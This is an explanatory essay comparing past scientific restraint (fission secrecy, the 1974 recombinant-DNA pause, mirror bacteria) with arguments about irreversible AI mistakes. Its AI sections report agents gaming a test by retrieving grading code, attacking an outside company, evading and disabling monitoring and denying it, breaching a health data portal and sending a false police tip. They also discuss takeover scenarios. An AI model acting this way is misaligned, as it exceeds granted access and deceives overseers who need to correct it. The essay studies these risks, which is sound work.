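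In March, Szilard and a colleague detected the neutrons at Columbia University, and so did Enrico Fermi's team. Fermi disliked secrecy, but both teams asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Joliot-Curie's team had already sent its first result to *Nature*, and in April it refused to withhold the next one. The Columbia teams then released their papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was somewhat too high. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

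One refusal was enough to end the arrangement. If ten teams each independently have a 95% chance of agreeing to keep quiet, the chance that they all agree is about 60%. With a hundred teams, it is about 0.6%. The team that goes ahead is also likely to be the one that worries least, whether or not it has judged the danger correctly. Bostrom and two colleagues later called this the "unilateralist's curse".

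A second attempt to keep fission research secret went better, and the case for secrecy was easier to make because Europe was at war. From 1940 American journals sent papers on fission to a committee of scientists, who could ask for a delay. Authors kept their claim to priority, because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and printed many of them after the war. Fermi and Szilard also withheld their finding that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

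But keeping research secret can alert others that it exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 biologists had a fairly easy way to splice together DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA, and the worry extended beyond Berg's experiment.

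In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Other work could continue. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few would remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

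James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against the restrictions. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes his complaint that colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". He later said he would rather eat the altered laboratory bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog.

Watson seems to have been right about the size of the risk. In the late 1970s NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Biologists have since done an enormous number of them without causing any known epidemic. But nobody had this evidence in 1974, and the pause lasted only seven months. The researchers could also test a bad case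 directly, in a sealed building, with a virus that infects mice, whereas testing a living mirror bacterium would require making one first.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Louis Pasteur discovered this in the 1840s by studying crystals from wine. The two forms contain the same atoms but can affect living things differently, because many molecules in the body are also left- or right-handed. As Zadeh mentions, one form of the compound carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

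All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not flip every molecule at once, so such an organism could come only from a laboratory.

Single mirror molecules are fairly safe because they cannot reproduce. They are also useful because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so drugs made from them may last longer. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, writes that dozens of research groups, some at drug companies, have worked on mirror proteins, DNA and RNA over the past three decades.

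The warning about mirror organisms appeared in *Science* in December 2024, with 38 signatories and a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria poorly because much of immune recognition depends on molecules fitting together. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut and are cleared by the immune system, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. Plants and animals rely on similar kinds of recognition, so one type of mirror bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of species.

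Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many tiny predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but they could still use some nutrients that have no handedness.

Mirror bacteria could do harm even if they grew slowly. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day and predators kill half of them, so their numbers stay level. If a mirror bacterium divided only once every ten days, but nothing killed its descendants and food didn't run out, there would be about 69 billion of them after 360 days (2³⁶). If hunger or competition killed more than about 7% of them each day, the population would shrink.

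Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could undo a large release of the bacteria. Drugs or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat every susceptible species in every ecosystem. They also distrust built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Accidents or evolution could defeat these safeguards, and once someone had made a contained version, others could copy the method and leave the safeguard out. The point of no return might therefore be the first success in the laboratory, before any release.

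### How much of this is certain?

Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to build mirror cells. In February 2019, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. Later that year the foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that included the biochemist Kate Adamala. China's national science foundation and the European Commission also supported work in this direction, even though a 1992 article in *Science* had already warned of the danger. Adamala told Zadeh that her change of mind was "very gradual".

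In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with a long-standing interest in extreme risks, began supporting biosecurity research that included mirror life. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also backs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the discussion. Adamala and several others gave up an ambition of their own, and most of the 38 say they began as sceptics, which makes it less likely that this funding has encouraged alarm. At Brookhaven, by contrast, the laboratory that wanted to run the collider chose the people who judged its safety.

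Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive. He told Zadeh that mirror bacteria would face fierce competition from natural organisms and couldn't eat the same food as them, and that supporters of a moratorium haven't taken this seriously enough. In the pond example, he expects the death rate to be above 7%, though nobody can measure it because mirror bacteria don't exist. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the technical report, thinks there would be enough food for slow growth and too few predators to stop it.

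The claim about immunity is also uncertain. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) notes that the sugar chains on cells, which help the immune system distinguish its own body from invaders, already vary in handedness between species. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but this is not evidence about immune defences. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test immune responses next, using methods that would not bring the creation of a mirror organism any closer. Even people who already support a ban have good reason to want these tests, because a reassuring result could prevent a lot of unnecessary regulation.

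The decision whether to create mirror bacteria themselves doesn't depend much on who is right about the risk. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they would kill a billion people amounts to a million expected deaths. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. The main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, and chemists may be able to make enough of those without bacteria.

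Ellington also fears that trying to stop something 25 years in advance will block discoveries no one can foresee, as banning the transistor to protect teenagers from social media might have done. This objection is harder to answer than his other one. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, adds that a hypothetical catastrophe draws attention away from biological threats that already exist. Both objections are stronger against limits on neighbouring research than against a ban on the organism.

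### The mirror ribosome

The hardest argument is about where research toward mirror cells should stop. Every cell uses ribosomes to build proteins. A mirror ribosome would build mirror proteins, which could speed up the search for new drugs, but it would also be one of the most important missing parts of a mirror cell.

Zhu has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome and wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still "years away". He has warned against hasty bans while so much remains unknown. John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States, told Zadeh that success would change the usual estimate that someone could make mirror life in 10 to 30 years. WHO reports that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line.

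| Where to stop | What people would give up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mirror organism | Very little | By then, someone may need only one more step |
| Making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Little, since most drug research needs only a few | Regulators must decide how much of a set is too much |
| Making a mirror ribosome | A possible route to cheaper drugs | Many researchers who don't want mirror life would object |
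| Making large mirror molecules at all | Existing medical research | It would stop work that almost everyone considers safe |

Adamala and colleagues would stop at the first two lines and leave research on individual mirror molecules free of new restrictions. They also suggest monitoring purchases of some specialised materials. Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but told Ireland that he could accept one for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. That compromise would preserve most of the medical benefit, but it would depend on every future owner of the technology keeping a promise, and having a working mirror ribosome would bring them much closer to breaking it.

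A speaker at GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a meeting held by a Geneva foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks. Narrow lines are easier to agree on and enforce, but they give less warning, which matters more than usual here because the last step may be irreversible.

### From statements to rules

Scientists responded quickly. In February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, another conference took place at Asilomar. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Meetings followed in Paris in June 2025 and then in Manchester, and organisers planned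 another in Singapore for autumn 2026.

Official bodies have mostly recommended limits on mirror-life research rather than imposed them. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for clear red lines, perhaps set by a dedicated global forum, well before mirror life becomes feasible. In November 2025 the American organisation Renaissance Philanthropy announced that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms, and several other American funders have taken similar positions. Britain's main public research funder took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once, because he thought a rule against directly trying to create mirror life was "a simple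 ask".

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, thinks funders and journals should enforce the limits because scientific careers depend on them. Her own example shows how this can fail. NIH paused funding for certain experiments with dangerous viruses for three years, until 2017. Lentzos says a number of papers came out immediately afterwards, as though work had continued during the pause. Some of that work may have been legitimate, since the pause did not cover every experiment or funding source.

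The United States has since adopted a firmer rule. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Two footnotes include the "creation of mirror organisms" in this category. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

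The policy has several gaps:

- It controls federal money. An institution that receives such money must also report dangerous work paid for by others, but an institution without any is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation.
- Research falls under the ban only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A researcher who agreed with Ellington might argue that a mirror organism couldn't. Federal reviewers could overrule that judgement, but researchers make the first assessment themselves.
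- It does not mention mirror ribosomes. Officials might treat work on them as *potentially* dangerous, which would send it to an independent review board instead of banning it.

Agencies and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to implement many of the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the rules' vague wording will cause confusion.

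### Secrecy or openness?

Unlike Szilard, who tried to hide a danger, the biologists chose to publish their warning about mirror life. Their report could give a malicious reader ideas, but the basic idea had been in print since 1992, and scientists can't avoid a danger they haven't heard of. At a synthetic-biology competition in Paris in October 2025, Zadeh watched a speaker poll the audience of the only session on mirror life, and most had heard of it only briefly or not at all.

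*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that secrecy would be impossible, because the materials and skills already exist around the world, and destabilising, because hidden work would make rivals suspicious. It recommends that the United States work closely with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if the country suspects that another is trying.

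Nobody could have made that promise about nuclear weapons in 1939, because letting Hitler build them first looked disastrous. A country would lose nothing by finishing second in a race to build mirror bacteria, since a release could harm its maker as much as anyone else. This makes restraint much easier, as long as governments believe the science. Kalra and colleagues worry about people who reject the warnings, think they can control the risk, or imagine they could use mirror life as a controllable weapon.

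### When does restraint work?

| | Fission, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laboratories | Several, in rival countries | Dozens, many reliant on public money | None yet, though a number could make parts |
| Commercial value | Uncertain, but military value was enormous | Small at first, large within a decade | Low for the bacteria, higher for mirror molecules |
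| Visibility of the work | Small experiments, easy to hide | Easy to hide, but researchers wanted to publish | Leading groups are known, but early steps resemble drug research |
| Distance from success | Weeks from the key measurement | Already possible | Probably 10 to 30 years |
| Result | Failed within three months | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules | No known attempt to make one |

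Three cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show which condition matters most. They do suggest that many laboratories can cooperate if they give up little by holding back. The 1974 pause held even though far more people could have broken it than the 1939 agreement. Biologists expected to return to work soon, and they shared the same funders and journals. They also feared stricter rules from politicians if they didn't act.

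Restraint is easier when research is still far from succeeding, because few people have built careers or companies on it. But people must then argue over an organism that nobody can examine. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early for new rules, and she asks how they would recognize when it no longer is. When her team took experts through plausible scenarios, many concluded that existing controls were inadequate.

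Commercial demand weakens most of these conditions. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, started in 1976 and soon joined a race to make insulin in bacteria. The NIH rules did not bind privately funded companies, though many said they would follow them. In 1977 a university team in the same race used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results. The breach was probably harmless, and NIH approved the carrier a few months later. But it happened within a year of the rules being issued, and the scientists involved had every reason to know them.

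Funders and journals have little influence over a company that pays for its own research and doesn't need to publish. Restricting a profitable technology would require laws that cover private work, and these would be easier to pass before investors had much to lose. It also helps if customers can get the same benefit in a safer way. If chemical synthesis can supply enough mirror molecules for medicine, as WHO thinks possible, a ban on mirror bacteria would remove one way of making the drugs but wouldn't prevent their production. There is no safer substitute when the dangerous ability is the product itself, as it may be with the most capable AI.

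Commercial value can also change. If mirror drugs became a large industry and chemists couldn't make them cheaply enough, companies would have a strong reason to want mirror ribosomes, and some might eventually want mirror cells. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to lower the cost and let a wider range of people try.

### Has the restraint on mirror life held?

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra et al., 2026) confirmed in November that mirror life did not exist. This is almost no evidence that restraint is working, because nobody could have made mirror life by then even without restraint.

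The record of attempts is more informative, and it is encouraging but incomplete. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be working on a mirror organism, and that the projects governments once funded have ended or changed direction. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues write in their proposed strategy for the United States that some laboratories "have articulated the goal" of building a mirror cell, but their summary does not say whether any still hold it. Neither account would include a secret programme, and the Soviet Union ran a large one on biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them.

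Better evidence would come from checking the controls. Funders could publish how many proposals they have refused and why. Suppliers could report suspicious orders, and auditors could place fake ones to see how many the suppliers catch. Inspectors would also need a way to recognise the organism. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of an American workshop, lists detection among attendees' technical questions. Laws in the United States, China and Europe that cover private laboratories would show that governments are prepared to enforce more than grant conditions.

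The first serious test of this restraint will probably come if somebody builds a working mirror ribosome. If its makers announced it promptly, let outsiders inspect how they used it and kept it out of cells, the restraint would have held even though breaking it had become easier and more profitable. If they kept it secret, or if other laboratories began building the remaining parts of a mirror cell, governments might have only a few years to respond.

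## Can mistakes with advanced AI be undone?

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so biologists can still avoid that mistake. AI companies already train more capable systems every few months, and they mostly expect to fix problems as they find them. This is reasonable as long as people survive the problems. Some researchers think that AI will eventually become powerful enough for a single mistake to be irreversible, and that nobody can safely rehearse for that situation.

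### The one-try argument

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives a full version of the argument (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It has four main premises:

1. If development continues, somebody will eventually build AI that could permanently overpower humanity if it tried.
2. Until then, people can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to do this.
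3. Methods that work on the weaker systems may fail on the stronger one. It will have options that no earlier system had, and an AI that behaved well when a takeover was hopeless might not do so when it could succeed.
4. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to try again.

Methods for keeping advanced AI safe have to work the first time, in conditions that nobody could test. Just as repaying a ten-dollar loan doesn't show that someone can be trusted with a billion dollars, good behavior in tests is weak evidence that an AI can be trusted with more power, because it may be able to tell when it has little to gain from misbehaving.

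Yudkowsky compares the problem to building space probes, which engineers can't retrieve after launch. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when NASA sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had built in a way to correct mistakes, but this mistake disabled it. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel had probably leaked into the wrong pipes during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the physics and could test the probe on Earth, but they couldn't reproduce the whole journey.

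Despite these failures, people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, mentions the Moon landing. Before Apollo 11 landed in 1969, Apollo 10 had flown to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, a rehearsal that was less dangerous than a landing but similar enough to be useful. Carlsmith also points out that having only one try isn't alarming if failure is very unlikely. Someone drinking from a new bottle of water would get no second try if it contained a deadly poison, but that is very unlikely. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, and on how much people can learn from weaker systems.

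The first premise may also be avoidable. Carlsmith says an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. He thinks people should keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI, so that none ever has this advantage. But the resistance would probably rely on other AI systems, for example to catch an AI hacker, and those systems might join the takeover. Preventing AI systems from coordinating would then be an important safeguard, but it might not be enough, because a war could give many systems a reason to seize power at about the same time without any agreement. People would have a better chance of stopping each system if they tried one by one over several years.

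### Can people learn in small steps?

Many researchers reply that AI becomes more capable gradually, so people can learn from each system about the next. A reader of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot "from experiments and trial and error". Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often confuses having only one critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Yudkowsky denies believing that people can't learn anything beforehand. He accepts that experiments help, but doubts that they will help enough.

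*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how developers might build more capable AI in steps. They first train AI on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, while they can still check that it follows instructions. They then ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, and that system builds the next. No system has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself. The plan requires that building a trustworthy 24-month system be no harder than a 12-month task.

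It also matters whether errors accumulate. Suppose a sound system has a 2% chance of producing a flawed successor. If flaws always pass to later generations, there is an 18% chance that the tenth generation is flawed and a 64% chance that the fiftieth is. But if a flawed system produces a sound successor 90% of the time, the chance that any given generation is flawed never rises much above 2%. The lower figure assumes that a flawed system would still try to build a sound one, which is plausible if the flaw is carelessness, but not if the system is deliberately hiding goals of its own.

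A commenter on the same essay doubts that people could check the work. A programmer can often test automatically whether an AI has cheated on a programming task, but it is much harder to tell whether a piece of alignment research will make the next AI safer or help it avoid oversight.

Small steps also don't remove the difference between failures that people can study and failures that kill them. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that people still have to generalise from the first kind to the second, however gradual the progress. But a small step should be easier to generalise across than a large one. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much knowledge would carry over. Another commenter, responding to Yudkowsky, describes the dispute as quantitative and says his essay doesn't settle that question.

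### Living with a state of vulnerability

People could lose control of AI for an afternoon or forever. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. One AI coding tool wiped a company's entire database after its users had told it not to change anything.
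- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage. People can still contain it, though perhaps at enormous cost. The boundary with deviation is roughly $1.4 billion in economic losses, based on a threshold that the US government has used for national emergencies.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

The degrees of loss of control combine severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios for losing control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so we can't tell from their graph whether larger accidents are harder to stop. They probably aren't always, because the Flash Crash was huge but brief, and a leaked model might do little damage but be impossible to recall.

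Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a world in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability, resources and authority to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The loss may not have started, but a single trigger would be enough to start it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error that has nothing to do with the AI's goals. For example, users discovered that a rare string of characters made some of OpenAI's early language models give bizarre answers.

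People could create this state by putting AI in charge of power grids, weapons or AI research, and giving it more authority each time it proved useful. An AI could also create it by getting around its restrictions. For now, Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires. They expect this restraint to weaken, because companies and governments will gain more from AI if they let it do more.

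Stix and colleagues think few courses of action stay safe once the world is vulnerable. Every sufficiently powerful system would have to avoid both misalignment and malfunction for as long as anyone used it. Even if researchers solved alignment, they couldn't prove that no unknown malfunction would occur. Each upgrade or new use would also change the risk, so a system that had been safe might not stay safe. Stix and colleagues conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that people would need layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning to prevent disaster indefinitely.

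This conclusion is too strong if it means that disaster is almost certain, because better safeguards might keep shrinking the risk. Most malfunctions also do no lasting harm, even in important systems. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and their prediction that society will eventually face a loss of control includes bounded cases, from which people could recover. Their argument gives much stronger support to the claim that nobody could certify such a world as safe. It also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which might never have an identifiable trigger.

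### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that most of the activity came from an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

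The attack was quick. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 11 July and started to wind down the next day, although the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) puts its length at six days. People took much longer to learn how large it was. Early accounts mentioned one or two agents, and the public learned of the other 700 or so only on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

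OpenAI had not regained full control when the attack ended. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. A later review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found several ways agents could avoid the monitoring OpenAI was using on 21 July. When that review began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

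This is real correction, but it came after the agents had attacked another company. The incident also bears on Carlsmith's hope of preventing AI systems from coordinating, because these agents were far too weak to take over the world, yet they found a way to work together when their developer thought it had separated them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told reporters that the agents kept coordinating even after finding the answers to the test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Researchers told Axios that better security alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents.

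In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the damage had been serious, officials could have done nothing to limit it during those three months. Once an agent has copied personal records, repairing the flaw in the portal doesn't make them private again.

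In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police said the problem took two months to detect and report, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An ordinary spam filter caught the tip, which limited the harm long before anyone knew an AI had sent it. Anthropic later removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

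None of these incidents is known to have caused losses close to $1.4 billion, so Stix and colleagues would presumably count them as deviations. The incidents support the claim that people can learn from small failures, but they also show that the learning was slow, even though the agents did little to hide. *Planned Obsolescence*'s "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

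A less dramatic incident may be more worrying for anyone who relies on being able to correct mistakes. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. As with Viking 1, the error damaged the equipment that people needed to find and correct errors, although OpenAI, unlike NASA, could still reach its computers.

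### Weaknesses that AI finds first

AI can also reveal dangers that already existed. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because older methods would fail against a large quantum computer. One paper described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The other three supported the security of some lattice systems, so the model also helped defenders.

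Outside experts responded quickly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack didn't break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The reviewers expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. Three days after publication, the US standards agency NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

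Replacing a broken standard would take far longer than assessing an attack. NIST asked for candidates in 2016 and published the finished standards in 2024, and in 2022 the US government set a goal of moving its own systems by 2035. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for whether such a schedule is too slow. Let *x* be the number of years for which information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. Some secrets will be exposed if

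*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose that medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs 9 years to change its systems. Its records are at risk if anyone can break the old encryption within 29 years, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them later. A discovery by AI could suddenly shorten the time until the encryption can be broken by a decade. The hospital could protect new messages by changing its encryption, but not copies that somebody had already made.

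OpenAI and Anthropic were more secretive about a separate group of discoveries, which concerned weaknesses in encryption that people already use. They told the US government about the weaknesses without publishing them. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that American officials urged a faster move to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

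Keeping the details of a weakness secret gives defenders time if nobody else finds it. But rivals who hear that a weakness exists learn that it is worth searching for, much as Flyorov was alerted in 1942 when American physics journals went silent. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing discoveries carefully without slowing research, because they may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The case for secrecy is strongest when a repair is nearly ready. If replacing the encryption will take ten years, another group with a similar model could easily find the same weakness before the work is finished.

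So far, institutions have been able to assess the weaknesses AI finds as fast as it finds them, at least among the published results. It is still unknown whether they can fix them in time. The companies that found these weaknesses also reported them to a government, which an attacker wouldn't have done. These findings modestly support Nielsen's fear that AI will find recipes for ruin faster than people can, though a weakness in encryption is much easier to survive than most of the dangers he had in mind.

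### How much time is there?

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it estimates that horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow by a factor of

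2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

each year. The best public models now reach about 27 hours, so a year from now they would reach about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. During the three months before the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach, the horizon would have grown by almost 80%. A longer horizon isn't the same as a greater ability to do harm, and the trend may not last. But a law that took two years to pass would have to deal with agents whose horizons were a hundred times longer than those its authors had studied.

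Christiano had argued that people could learn by trial and error, but he now thinks there may be little time for it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is one expert's forecast, and Mowshowitz notes that many are sceptical.

Amodei has taken a middle position. He says that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted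 the delay. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

A six-week delay probably adds very little safety by itself. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress toward those capabilities doesn't stop.

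Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, to stop AI from accelerating its own development out of control. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They say the delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

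| Measure | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Waiting 60 days with every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

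Lifland and Gould and Bostock rely on the same group's modelling, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other. If that modelling overestimates how fast AI can improve itself, all these figures could be wrong. Even the 126-day delay is only slightly longer than METR's time horizon takes to double, and much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

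Stronger limits might allow more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors check how companies use their computing power, and that companies shift most of it from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent a takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

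OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could monitor AI well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text less well and so stay within the limit, but could still be extremely capable.

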